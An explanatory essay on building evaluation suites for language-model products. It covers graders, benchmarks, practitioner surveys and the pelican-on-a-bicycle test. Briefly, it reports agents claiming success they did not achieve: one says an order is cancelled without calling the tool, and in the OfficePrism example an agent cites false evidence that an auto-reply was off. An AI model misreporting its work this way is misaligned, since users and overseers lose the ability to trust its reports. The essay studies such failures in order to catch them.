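# Why practical guidance on building evaluation suites for language models lags behind the agreement that they matter

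## What an evaluation suite is, and the complaint that nobody explains how to build one

An evaluation suite is a maintained collection of tests that a team uses to make decisions about an AI system, such as whether a new version is fit to release. Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, are hard to test because the same request can produce a different answer each time, and many differently worded answers may be right. The ordinary software method of comparing an output with one stored value therefore often fails. Developers call a test designed for these conditions an evaluation, or "eval". *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defines an eval as a test that gives an AI system an input and then applies grading rules to the output to measure success.

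People who build products on language models mostly agree that evals matter, but some of them have complained that they could not find out how to build them. Whether the complaint is fair depends on what building them involves, and a small example shows much of it.

### One cancelled order

Suppose an online shop runs an agent, a language model that can call tools such as a database search or a cancellation function. A customer with open orders for a desk lamp and a kettle asks the agent to cancel the lamp. Hamel Husain, who teaches a course on evals with Shreya Shankar, uses an order-cancellation agent as an example in hamel.dev's *AI Evals*. He suggests checking whether the agent selected the correct order and whether it waited for the cancellation tool to succeed before telling the customer that the order was cancelled.

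To turn this into an eval, the shop first writes a task: a database with the two orders in it, the customer's request, the shop's rules, and a success criterion, which here is that the lamp order ends with the status "cancelled" and the kettle order stays as it was. Each attempt by the agent is a trial, and the shop runs several because the agent's behaviour varies. The transcript, which practitioners also call a trace, is the full record of a trial, including messages and tool calls. A grader scores the trial. A program called the harness resets the database before each trial, runs the tasks, stores the transcripts and collects the grades. (The agent harness is separate software that lets the model call tools, and it is part of what the shop is testing.) A few dozen such tasks on cancellations, refunds and complaints, together with their graders and harness, make up a suite.

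An evaluation's result depends heavily on what the grader checks. An agent can write "Your lamp order is cancelled" without calling the cancellation tool. Anthropic therefore separates the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the trial ends. For a flight-booking agent, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, regardless of what the agent's last message tells the customer.

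*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test built on this principle at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. Its simulated shop has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a written policy that, for example, lets a customer cancel or modify a pending order only once. When the conversation ends, code compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced, and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed. Each check scores 0 or 1, and the two scores are multiplied (r = r_action × r_output), so an agent that gives the customer all the right facts but cancels the wrong order scores 0.

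The comparison works only if each task has a single correct end state, so the team rewrote the simulated customers' instructions after reading trial runs. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected those that the model rarely or never passed, to check whether ambiguous wording was the cause.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) compares grades based on an agent's reply alone with grades that also take in its actions and the final records. Its 555 tasks, written at the software company Salesforce, cover nine areas of business, including retail and customer support. Across the four systems tested, the reply-only grades overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points. In one trial the reply, the actions and their order all passed inspection, but the agent had run a $15.50 checkout twice. The error showed only in the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310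 instead of 155.

*OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work for agents, describes a subtler failure. A user wanted an automatic reply switched off. The agent wrote text into a field that should have held true or false, and the software treated any text there as "true", so the automatic reply stayed on. The agent then reported success and quoted the stored value and its timestamp as evidence, so someone reading the conversation would have had no reason to look further.

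Checking the database can also produce the wrong grade. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could reach the right end state while breaking the rules, for instance by issuing a return before the customer had confirmed it. Conversely, Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking task from τ-bench's successor, and that the eval counted its solution as a failure even though it was better for the customer than the expected one.

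Husain's second check, whether the agent waited for the tool, depends on the order of events, so the grader needs the transcript. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's author did not foresee. A suite can accommodate both views if it prescribes only the steps whose order matters to the customer. The lamp's owner cares that the cancellation went through before the message arrived, but not whether the agent searched by name or by order number.

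### Benchmarks and product evals

τ-bench and CRM-Agent-Bench are benchmarks, which is to say published sets of tasks that people use mainly to compare models. The shop needs product evals, which test its own application: the model together with the shop's prompts, search functions, tools and code. As Husain points out on hamel.dev, a high score on a general benchmark gives little information about a cancellation agent, since the benchmark has no access to the company's systems. The same division appears in OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025), with the names "frontier evals" for tests of models and "contextual evals" for tests of a particular product or workflow. Manu Goyal (2025), in *Why should anyone care about Evals?*, draws on his time in the self-driving car industry: an image classifier that improves from 98% to 99% accuracy does not show that the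 car avoids pedestrians.

Even a benchmark close to the shop's business is a rough guide. Banerjee and colleagues tested 16 systems, and the top eight finished within 2.88 percentage points of one another. A model called Muse Glimmer 30B came twelfth overall but first on customer support, with 85 of 125 tasks. A company that used the overall ranking to pick a model for its support desk would have passed it over.

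That table rests on one trial per task, so the support ranking is uncertain too. When the researchers repeated the test, the overall leader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 480 tasks in its second run and 480 in its third, but 30 tasks changed result between the two. More trials would settle the ranking, but the shop would still have to find out whether the agent can handle the shop's own rules and database.

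### New abilities and regressions

A pass rate of 40% can be acceptable or a reason to stop a release, depending on what the test is for. Anthropic recommends that tests of new abilities start with a low pass rate, so that the team has something to improve. Regression tests cover what the system already does well, so they should pass nearly every time. If the shop's agent has handled plain cancellations for months and its success rate on them drops from 100% to 90%, something has broken. If it handles only three in ten orders that have already partly shipped, the team knows what to work on next. Once the agent handles those cases reliably, the team can move them into the regression set.

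Some published advice looks contradictory without this distinction. Husain warns on hamel.dev that a team passing 100% of its evals is probably not challenging its system enough, and that a 70% pass rate might be more meaningful. That would be terrible advice for regression tests, because the shop would be accepting three failures in ten on ordinary cancellations, but it makes sense for tests of things the system cannot yet do reliably. A team should also score the two sets separately, because a prompt change that fixes five difficult tasks and breaks five easy ones leaves the combined score unchanged.

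Anthropic finds that, with the strongest current models, a pass rate of zero across many trials usually means the task's wording or grader is faulty.

### Code, models and people as graders

Code is the obvious grader for the lamp order because it is fast and gives the same result every time. But it rejects valid answers in a form its author did not expect. One τ-bench task requires the strings "54.04" and "41.64" in the agent's messages, so an agent that wrote the amounts in words would fail.

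A large language model (LLM) can also do the grading, and practitioners then call it an LLM judge. A judge can assess qualities that are hard to capture in a fixed rule, such as whether the agent explained a refusal clearly. But its verdicts can vary from run to run, and a team has to compare them with human judgments before relying on them. Banerjee and colleagues give their judge only the customer's instructions and the visible replies, and they don't let it overrule the code that inspects actions and records.

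Teams check an LLM judge against human experts, but experts are slow and expensive, so few teams could ask them to grade every trial after every change. Suites for agents typically combine all these graders. Code checks the order's status, an LLM judge reads the reply, and a person reviews a sample of the judge's decisions.

### The agreement and the complaint

People who build models and products often say that evals matter. In December 2024 Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, described test-driven development as the "boring yet crucial secret" behind good system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. She advised writing the tests first and then looking for a prompt that passes them. Simon Willison, a software developer, quoted the remark on his blog, which has dozens of posts about evals.

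Andrew Ng (2025), founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, went further in *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 1*. He called a disciplined process for evals and for tracing the causes of errors the "single biggest predictor" of how quickly a team makes progress on an agent. A month later, in November 2025, OpenAI urged business leaders to learn how to create evals for their own organisations, and said its internal teams had already built dozens.

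Some of this enthusiasm is commercial. Ng's letter promotes a course, Husain and Shankar sell one, and Goyal, who names executives from OpenAI and Anthropic among the advocates of evals, works for Braintrust, which sells evaluation software. There were also dissenters. By September 2025, the claim that Anthropic had built Claude Code, its programming agent, without evals had spread far enough that Husain and Shankar answered it in a Lenny's Newsletter interview, *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*. Anthropic says Claude Code began with quick changes in response to feedback from staff and users, and that the team added evals later, starting with narrow matters such as concision and file edits. That history gives more reason to dispute when to start using evals than whether they are worth having.

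People began complaining about the lack of guidance soon after the products appeared. On 31 March 2024, Willison wrote in *Your AI Product Needs Evals* that he knew he needed to move beyond "vibe checks", meaning trying a system by hand and judging by impression, but had been "lacking a thorough guide" to building evals productively. He was recommending a tutorial by Husain that he said met exactly this need.

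Willison was still making this complaint on 12 February 2025, when he wrote in *Building a SNAP LLM eval* that there "isn't nearly enough guidance about evals out there". He was praising Dave Guarino's account of testing models on the rules of SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. Guarino had also remarked that little accessible public writing existed about evals in specific domains.

Introductory guides to building evaluation suites existed by 2025, so the complaint that nobody explains how to build one is too strong if taken literally. Willison shared a guide he liked with each of his two complaints, and in between he linked to others, including Anthropic's documentation on writing test cases, with code examples. Instruction detailed enough for a reader to follow in a particular field seems to have been scarce, though Guarino was starting to provide it for food assistance.

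Others in the field had the same impression. In April 2025 Lenny Rachitsky, who writes a newsletter for product managers, introduced Khan's *Beyond vibe checks* (2025) by calling writing evals a core skill on which there was "very little specific advice". In the article that urged companies to create contextual evals, OpenAI acknowledged that "definitive processes have yet to emerge" for them and offered a broad framework instead.

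The difficulty persisted in 2026. Anthropic's *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026), the announcement of a talk that May, opens with the assertion that most teams shipping AI products cannot build evals that predict performance in production. The announcement is weak evidence because it advertises a talk about the remedy, and Willison's experience counts for more. At the end of July 2026 he described smevals, a small tool for running evals and his third attempt at the problem in several years, and reported that working out the vocabulary had taken the most time. He settled on "eval" for a whole collection of tasks, whereas Anthropic uses the word for a single test and calls the collection a suite.

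All of this evidence comes from a few well-placed and unusually articulate people. It does not establish how large the gap is for ordinary teams, or whether it has narrowed since 2025 as more guides have appeared. The cause is also unclear: good advice may be missing, or the work may depend so heavily on each product that general advice can cover little of it. To judge any guide, a reader needs to know what a serious suite for something like the cancellation agent would have to include.

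## How teams test their products in practice

In studies published between 2024 and 2026, researchers and companies asked large groups of people how they test what they build on language models. The most common answer was that they look at the outputs and judge them. Estimates of how many teams keep a set of test cases range from a quarter to about half. Some teams measure quality without knowing what they would change if the result were poor.

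The oldest of these studies, *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024), covers only Microsoft. It draws on interviews with 26 managers, engineers, data scientists and researchers who were adding language models to the company's products, followed by a survey emailed to 12,878 people who had contributed to repositories containing LLM code. Fewer than 3% replied, and 182 of the 332 responses concerned LLM components.

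Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied only agents in *Measuring Agents in Production*, which they first released in December 2025 and presented in revised form at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams, mostly in the Americas, and surveyed 306 practitioners. Only 86 of those surveyed had an agent in production or a pilot. Every question was optional, and 31 people answered the one about evaluation methods.

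Two larger surveys come from companies with a commercial interest in tools for AI engineers. *State of Agent Engineering* is based on 1,340 responses to a public survey that LangChain ran from 18 November to 2 December 2025. LangChain sells LangSmith, a product for monitoring and evaluating agents. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) presents a survey that Yaron's firm, Amplify Partners, ran with the software companies Notion and Vercel from 16 May to 15 June 2026. Amplify invests in companies that make products for AI engineers. Yaron reports 1,048 respondents, though Notion reports 1,053, and about 68% worked in organisations with fewer than 100 people.

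| Survey | Period | People check outputs | LLM judge | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues | published 2024 | 76.6% | 50.6% | no figure |
| Pan and colleagues | 2025 | 74% of 31 | 52% of 31 | 5 of 20 interviewed teams |
| LangChain | Nov–Dec 2025 | 59.8% of those running evals | 53.3% of those running evals | 52.4% |
| Yaron | May–June 2026 | 61% | 41% | 27% |

None of these groups is a random sample, and the questions differ, so the table cannot show a trend. For example, the apparent drop in the use of LLM judges in 2026 may be due to different denominators. LangChain's figure excludes the 29.5% of its respondents who ran no evals. Of all its respondents, about 38% used an LLM judge, which is close to Yaron's 41%.

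### What counts as human checking

Human checking comes first in every row, but the researchers counted different activities as human checking. The Microsoft figure of 76.6% is the share of respondents who mentioned spending any manual effort on evaluation. *Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) misquotes it as the share of effort that goes into manual testing. The paper also gives 36.3% as the share of teams with proper evaluation mechanisms, but that figure is the share of respondents who reported lacking them or having inconsistent practices.

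Pan and colleagues write in their abstract that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure means only that 23 of 31 people used any human checking. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The 23 also include teams in which people approve an agent's work while it is in use. At one company, an agent recommends fixes for system failures and engineers carry them out. This protects the company from a bad fix but doesn't give the team a test it can rerun after the next change.

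In the 2026 survey, "manual review / vibe checks" was a single option, so a team of lawyers who grade a hundred answers against written criteria would choose the same one as a developer who tries three prompts.

Interviews give a clearer idea of what people do. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work on LLM products, for 45 to 60 minutes each. They included designers, engineers, data scientists, researchers and marketers, in organisations ranging from fewer than five people to Fortune 500 companies. Most used models through a provider's interface and did not train their own.

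The researchers sorted what they heard into ten practices. Four are ways of testing: informal checks (12 participants), feedback from users (17), review by experts (15) and automated tests (13). Three concern the design of tests: working out criteria, choosing metrics and turning one-off checks into reusable ones. The other three are organisational: agreeing with colleagues on what to measure, documenting methods (which only six participants described), and arguing for time and money.

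Few of the 12 who made informal checks could explain clearly what they did, and those few described quite different routines. The designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for several fictional characters, considered whether each line would sound like a real person if spoken aloud, and entered marks in a large spreadsheet. A data scientist who built tools for law enforcement tried some prompts by hand to learn what to look for, then generated a bigger batch of outputs with different models and settings and gave it to users to rate.

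Feedback from users was more common but often hard to interpret. A participant who worked on legal research found thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons of little use, because an answer can be wrong in many ways and the buttons don't record which. Another, who tested a voice assistant for cars, had seen a user delighted by behavior that engineers identified as a bug.

Automated tests had the worst reputation. Some participants consulted public leaderboards when choosing a model, but one called general benchmarks "bordering on useless" for his own product. Only three participants actively used LLM judges. At Microsoft, about half of respondents had tried them, and most of those found them at least somewhat useful. However, 65.6% of respondents reported that LLM evaluations are unreliable and often need several attempts. Nahar and colleagues noticed that teams even used an LLM judge to check the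 syntax of generated code, which an ordinary program can do reliably.

### Fewer test sets than logs

Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark set of their own, meaning a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. These teams relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, in which different users receive different versions and the team compares the results. Of the other five, one wrote its tasks from scratch with answers from experts, and four assembled theirs from existing test cases, logs and support tickets.

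Pan and colleagues list seven teams that relied on expert review while they built test sets from scratch, and at least two of those teams must be among the fifteen.

The interviewed teams had practical reasons for the delay. Regulated industries have little public data, so teams there spent months collecting and labelling their own. A maker of voice agents adapted its product to each client's tools and local way of speaking, which made a common test set impractical. For an agent that handles insurance approvals, the first sign of a mistake may be a late approval for a patient or a loss of money. Coding agents are easier to test because the team can compile the program and run its existing tests.

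Some of van der Maden and colleagues' participants had looked for help and not found it. One complained that the available frameworks were "all academic and none of them have been tested in product", so her team built its own methods without knowing whether they were sound. Another said his team had struggled to find a good way to evaluate its internal assistant and had "ended up with just some sort of vibe, feeling". These remarks are more direct evidence of a gap in guidance than any of the percentages, though they come from two people.

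In LangChain's survey, 52.4% of respondents said their organisation ran offline evaluations, meaning tests on a prepared set of inputs before release. That is twice Pan and colleagues' figure for test sets. Some of the difference probably comes from definitions. A team that reruns ten saved prompts and reads the answers could be counted in LangChain's 52.4%, but it would meet Pan and colleagues' definition only if it had also written down the expected outputs.

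The wording of a question also affects the answers within a single survey. In 2026, 11% of Yaron's respondents said they had no formal evaluation process, but 29% said they had no evals layer among their software tools. Manual review may explain the difference, since a team can call it a process without having any software for it.

Recording what a system does is much more common than testing it. In LangChain's survey, 89% of respondents had some form of monitoring, and 62% could inspect an agent's individual steps and tool calls. Among those with an agent in production, the figures were 94% and 71.5%, while 22.8% ran no evals. LangChain sells tools for both monitoring and evals and benefits if readers decide they need more evals, but Pan and colleagues' interviews support the same conclusion.

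Most of these teams therefore already have logs they could use to build a test set, but somebody still has to choose cases and decide what a good result would have been. That person may not be allowed to read the logs. At Microsoft, privacy rules often kept developers from reading customers' conversations. Some teams there had a language model rate the conversations and report only the ratings, which show a drop in quality but give the developer no example to study.

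### A groundedness score of 0.5

A team can run a test and still have difficulty turning the result into an improvement. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the "results-actionability gap" and found it in 17 of their 19 interviews. Fewer participants had trouble agreeing on the aims of evaluation (10), defining quality (13), choosing a method (13) or overcoming technical obstacles such as unreliable infrastructure (10).

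One participant, who worked on a case management product, held a meeting about what to measure and realised that her colleagues "were all talking about completely different things". They settled on groundedness, the extent to which an answer is supported by the documents the customer provided. The product managers understood it best, and it was the idea the group was "rejecting the least".

She then asked what the team would do about a groundedness score of 0.5. The developers did not want to answer, and the best plan they offered was "we'll monitor for trends". When she asked whether the company would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody replied.

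The team had not decided what score would be too low for release. That decision depends on how much risk is acceptable, given what happens to a customer who receives an unsupported answer, and the team would still have had to make it with a more precise metric. Engineers also bring unhelpful expectations from ordinary software. An interviewee at Microsoft described colleagues who wanted every test to pass, although 63 failures on a benchmark might just show where the system's limits were.

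The team also could not tell from the score what had gone wrong. Suppose that 0.5 means half of the answers were judged to contain a claim that the documents do not support. The search function may have fetched the wrong documents, or the model may have received the right ones and added unsupported claims. The documents may not have contained the answer, in which case the assistant should have said so. An LLM judge may also have marked supported answers as unsupported. Each of these faults needs a different fix, but any of them could produce the same score. The team would have to read the failed cases and sort them by cause, which practitioners call error analysis.

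Other participants also described trouble tracing faults. One asked, "Which dials do I change?" Another had to write a separate set of tests to find out which of six interacting components had caused a failure.

Comments from people can be just as hard to act on. One team showed its training chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. This had not occurred to the team. They accepted the criticism but could not tell from it whether to change the tone of the prompt, the chatbot's persona, the length of its replies or the order of the conversation.

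Teams that do make a change usually start with the prompt. In the 2026 survey, according to Notion, 80% of respondents used prompting to adapt a model's behaviour, while 59% adjusted its use of tools and 49% used retrieval. Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026) calls this reliance on prompts "a bit primitive". Starting with the prompt is reasonable because prompts are easy to edit, but a new prompt is unlikely to fix a search function that fetches the wrong document.

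Van der Maden and colleagues recommend planning evaluation together with the product. For each component, a team would write down the most likely failure, how they would notice it, and what they could adjust in response. They also advise changing one thing at a time and recording the effect. One participant already used a similar method from safety engineering. His team listed what must not happen, derived requirements from the list, and linked every test to a requirement, so they could tell from a failed test which requirement the product had broken.

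The advice is sensible, but it rests on what participants reported about their own projects, and the researchers did not test whether teams that follow it improve faster. The figure of 17 out of 19 also needs some care because it combines people who could not find a fault, people who had no plan for a bad score and people whose managers released the product anyway. Better diagnosis would help the first group, but it would do little for a team whose colleagues respond to a known problem, as one participant put it, with "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later."

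### Are informal checks a stopgap?

Nahar and colleagues list manual testing among teams' problems because it is laborious and inefficient. Van der Maden and colleagues disagree with this assessment. They argue that informal checks and similar methods may be a necessary adaptation to language models, and that researchers should support them instead of trying to replace them. They note that practitioners relied heavily on manual checking in their own study, at Microsoft, and in research by Zhou and colleagues on people who worked on text generation before the boom in language models. They offer four reasons for this reliance.

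One reason given for testing informally is that general-purpose models fit particular products imperfectly. A team that uses a model through a provider's interface usually cannot retrain it, and public benchmarks are a poor guide to its product, so it has to write its own tests. But those tests could be formal, so this is a weak reason for informal ones.

The argument that there are often no right answers to test against is more convincing. Outputs vary from run to run, there is often no ready-made test data, and users can reasonably disagree about what is good. A team can deal with the variation by running each task several times, as τ-bench does. Disagreement about quality is harder to remove. The makers of the training chatbot could not have tested for a patronising tone they had not noticed, and they learned about it only because somebody tried the product and objected.

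Van der Maden and colleagues also argue that familiar metrics no longer lead to action. In older machine-learning systems, engineers might retrain the model after an alert that the incoming data had changed. When a chatbot scores low, the next step is less obvious, so teams turn to human judgment. Yet the same interviews show that human judgment has this weakness too, since a comment such as "patronising" identifies the faulty component no better than a score of 0.5 does.

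Teams' remaining reason for not adopting new evaluation tools is that learning them takes more effort than it seems to be worth. They fall back on spreadsheets, which become hard to maintain as the product grows. Simpler tools or better instructions would reduce the problem, so the reliance on spreadsheets looks more like a stopgap than a reason to reject evaluation tools.

The interviews cannot show whether informal checks are indispensable or whether nobody has shown practitioners a better method, because practitioners would say they depend on the checks in either case. The researchers spoke to 19 people, recruited partly through professional networks, and did not watch any of them at work. Eleven described trying to make their checks more systematic, and most of those eleven had not got as far as they wanted, which is compatible with either explanation. Van der Maden and colleagues acknowledge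 that treating some difficulties as fundamental rather than temporary reflects their own perspective.

The surveys also leave open whether teams need manual review or only rely on it until they adopt formal tests. Manual review was still the most common method in mid-2026, and Yaron said it comes first every year. Teams may be unable to do without it. However, 64% of her respondents had no more than three years' experience in AI, so a steady supply of newcomers could keep the figure high even if each team eventually moved on to formal tests. Microsoft's teams had data scientists and internal tools and still did a lot by hand, which is some evidence that manual review is necessary. Pan and colleagues also suggest that human involvement may last as a deliberate design choice, but their main evidence is that agents stop after a few steps for a person to intervene. A team could keep that safeguard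 and still automate most of its tests.

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of an informal check can become a written procedure. It draws on a survey of 51 volunteers, 82% of whom had tested models with their own prompts or tasks, and on 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, articles and videos. It concludes that people personalize both what they ask and how they judge the answer.

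The researchers then automated both parts. A language model wrote a profile from a short description of a user and reworded coding problems to suit that person. An LLM judge compared two models' answers from the same person's point of view. In one pairing, with a simulated beginner as the user, a model that won 3% of comparisons on the original problems won 77% on the personalised ones. It won only 6% when the problems were reworded without being personalised, so rewording alone does not explain the difference.

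The experiment supports part of each position. Personal checks can reveal a preference that a standard test misses, as van der Maden and colleagues would expect, and at least some of the method can be written down and repeated. But the beginner was simulated, a language model chose the winners, and the tasks were short coding problems. People who compare models for their own use also have a simpler job than a team deciding whether a product is fit for thousands of customers.

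A better test would give some teams detailed help with building a suite, leave similar teams to work as before, and then count the faults that informal checks catch and the suites miss. None of these researchers ran such a comparison. Until somebody does, it seems reasonable to treat the need for judgment and the lack of records as separate issues. People will probably always have to decide what a good answer is, but they can write down their reasons. One of van der Maden and colleagues' participants, who worked on an educational product, noted what he liked and disliked about its outputs until he had a long list of signs of quality. He gave the list to a language model, which picked out strong and weak passages, and he made the final decision himself.

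## Two informal beginnings: a pelican on a bicycle and a food-assistance eval

Simon Willison, who complained in 2024 and 2025 about the lack of guidance on evals, also runs one of the best-known informal tests of language models, in which he asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Dave Guarino, whose writing on food assistance Willison recommended, started just as informally, by asking chatbots questions and noting which answers were good. Guarino then turned his notes into written tasks with expected answers. Willison mostly kept judging the drawings by eye, but another blogger, Dylan Castillo, turned the pelican test into a controlled experiment.

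### A drawing written as code

Willison (2024), in *Pelicans on a bicycle*, sent the request "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle" to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. He chose it because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that no such file existed yet for the models to learn from.

SVG, short for Scalable Vector Graphics, is a format that describes a picture in text, as a list of shapes, paths and coordinates. A model that produces only text can therefore draw by writing SVG code. According to *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of research on code that produces images, this is difficult because the code has to produce an image that looks right and also be compact and sensibly organised. To draw a pelican on a bicycle, the model has to choose coordinates that make the frame reach both axles, usually without seeing the result. It also has to get the bird's legs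 to the pedals, with no real example to copy. An early attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet consisted of two circles joined by a triangle, with a grey oval for the bird's body.

The test spread partly because new models were arriving so quickly. In a June 2025 talk, *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, Willison counted 30 significant releases in six months. Anyone can also compare two drawings at a glance, without knowing what a benchmark score means. By 20 November 2026 Willison had published 161 posts about the pelicans, and the pelican had appeared in promotional videos from Google and OpenAI. The owner of one software product found the prompt among requests from people abusing its free trial. Willison presumes they were using it to work out which model the product ran on.

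Willison has no written rule for scoring the drawings, and he usually generates only one for each model or setting. Glaser (2025), in *Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle*, points out that a single attempt doesn't measure an agent's ability to look at a drawing and improve it. A good drawing also isn't evidence that a model can follow a shop's cancellation policy.

For a while the drawings did seem to track general ability. In a blog post of 16 April 2026, Willison recalled that better pelicans had mostly come from more useful models, although he had always meant the test as a joke. That day a 21-gigabyte version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6, running on his laptop, had drawn a better pelican than Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.7, and he very much doubted that it was the more useful model. The earlier correlation may have arisen because new models were improving at most things at once, so that almost any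 skill would have risen along with usefulness. In a May talk, *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), Willison said the pelican had "firmly exceeded its limits as a useful benchmark".

He kept asking models for pelicans, and some of the later drawings were informative in ways he had not planned. In November 2026 he compared Google's Gemini 4 models at their highest effort setting. Carbon, one of the larger ones, produced a detailed seaside scene in just over four minutes for 20 cents, while Hydrogen produced a plain one in 19 seconds for 4 cents. At its maximum setting, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used up its tokens on thinking, at a cost of $1.28, before it had drawn anything. In August Willison had blamed Gemini 3.7 Flash for a broken drawing, then found that the bug was in his own rendering tool. In formal evals, too, a fault in the harness can look like a fault in the model.

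### Would a laboratory get caught?

Readers often asked Willison how he knew that AI companies weren't training their models for his test. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) replied that they would get caught. If a model ever drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would test it on other creatures and vehicles, and a sharp drop in quality would expose the training. He added that even the best pelicans still looked awful, so any such training was going badly. He also reported that an OpenAI employee had denied working on SVG art, and joked that he hoped to trick several companies into spending vast sums on cheating until he got a great picture.

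This argument applies only if a company trains on pelicans and neglects everything else. In February 2026 Google announced Gemini 3.1 Pro and advertised its improved SVG animation. Willison (2026) reported in *Gemini 3.1 Pro* that Google's Jeff Dean posted a video with an animated pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car and an ostrich on roller skates. A model trained on many such scenes would pass Willison's check.

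Willison also kept some prompts unpublished. Many people who compare models have a personal stock of such questions, and Itzhak and colleagues list recurring test prompts among users' common strategies. In April 2026 the laptop model's pelican gave Willison a "little glint of suspicion", so he used up one of his secret backups, a flamingo on a unicycle. He preferred the laptop model's drawing again, partly for a comment in its SVG code about the flamingo's sunglasses, and wrote that it had "a lot of charisma". Another judge might have preferred Claude's drawing, which Willison called competent but slightly dull.

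Companies can't train on a private question, but other people can't check the result. Once the owner publishes the question, companies can train on it, and the owner needs another. A large public collection of prompts makes narrow training less worthwhile. *LLM SVG Generation Benchmark* (Willison, 2025) describes one by Tom Gally, who tested nine models on 30 prompts of the same form as the pelican prompt, including an octopus operating a pipe organ. Gally's prompts show which models draw well in general. To find out whether a model has had special training on pelicans, a tester needs prompts that keep the pelican or the bicycle from the original.

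### Castillo's grid

Castillo (2026) built such a set in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*. He combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat) to make 48 prompts, which he worded almost exactly like Willison's. Seven models from different companies drew each combination three times, for a total of 1,008 drawings. The experiment cost about $80.

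One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action, each from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings. Another, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, recorded which way the subject faced and what else was in the picture.

The plain averages showed no sign of special training. The pelican ranked sixth of the eight animals, the bicycle fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd of the 48 combinations. But a company could train a model heavily on a difficult subject, and the model might still draw it worse than an easier one, such as a cat in a boat. Bicycles seem to be difficult, since the judge found a missing or disconnected part in two thirds of the bicycle drawings.

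Castillo therefore used a regression to separate difficulty from favouritism. In outline, it divides the score of each drawing as follows:

score = difficulty of the combination + company's general level + company's pelican effect + company's bicycle effect + company's extra effect for a pelican on a bicycle + chance

The pelican effect applies only to drawings that include a pelican, the bicycle effect only to drawings that include a bicycle, and the extra effect only to drawings with both. Suppose pelicans on bicycles average 3.5 across all seven companies. One company draws everything 0.2 points better than average, and its pelicans and bicycles are each a further 0.1 better. Its pelicans on bicycles should score about 3.9. If they scored 4.4, the unexplained 0.5 would suggest the company had trained for that particular picture.

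No company had a clear excess of this kind. The largest was 0.35 points, for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. If the model had no real advantage, a difference at least that large would turn up by chance about 12% of the time (p = 0.12). Castillo had noticed GLM-5.2's first pelican on a bicycle before he ran the analysis, but the model had also drawn what he called a pretty cool heron on a skateboard.

The pelican effects ran from −0.11 to +0.14 and were all compatible with chance. Among the bicycle effects, Gemini 3.5 Flash stood out at +0.27, with a p-value of 0.022. But Castillo ran 21 tests, and about one in 20 will fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. A standard correction for the number of tests lowers the threshold to about 0.002, which the Gemini result does not meet.

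He also looked for signs that models had memorised a particular scene. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, the only unanimous combination, but so did 81% of all bicycle drawings and 78% of all pelican drawings, and two other combinations reached 20 out of 21. Recurring objects were no stronger evidence of memorisation, since every flamingo in a boat was drawn with a sun.

### What the grid could miss

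Castillo's estimates for the pelican on a bicycle are based on three drawings per company, and their margins of error average about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. So a company could have gained half a point from special training without Castillo detecting it. He would have needed about four times as many drawings to halve the margins, which would have cost roughly $320.

The regression also compares each company with the average of the seven. If all of them had trained on Willison's prompt with equal success, the combination would have looked easier and no company would have stood out. The low rank of the pelican on a bicycle makes a large shared improvement unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

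Castillo acknowledges that his design cannot detect training on SVG drawings in general, because such training would raise a company's scores across the whole grid. He considers this training the more plausible explanation for good pelicans and says that Google does it openly. It gives people who need diagrams a better model, but anyone who takes the pelican as a sign of general ability will overrate that model.

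The judge is another weak point. Castillo did little to align its ratings with his own, and he didn't check whether it would give the same drawing the same score twice. A preference for one company's style would do little harm, since it would raise all of that company's scores together, but inconsistent ratings could hide a real effect.

One of the prompts was faulty too. Castillo wrote "plane" instead of "airplane", and models often drew an animal standing on a flat surface. Gemini found no vehicle in 25 of the 168 plane drawings.

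Willison (2026) called the study excellent and far more diligent than his own spot checks. The study and his November 2025 argument make crude cheating on the pelican test unlikely, but they can't restore the test's value as a measure of anything except drawing.

### An asset limit that most applicants never face

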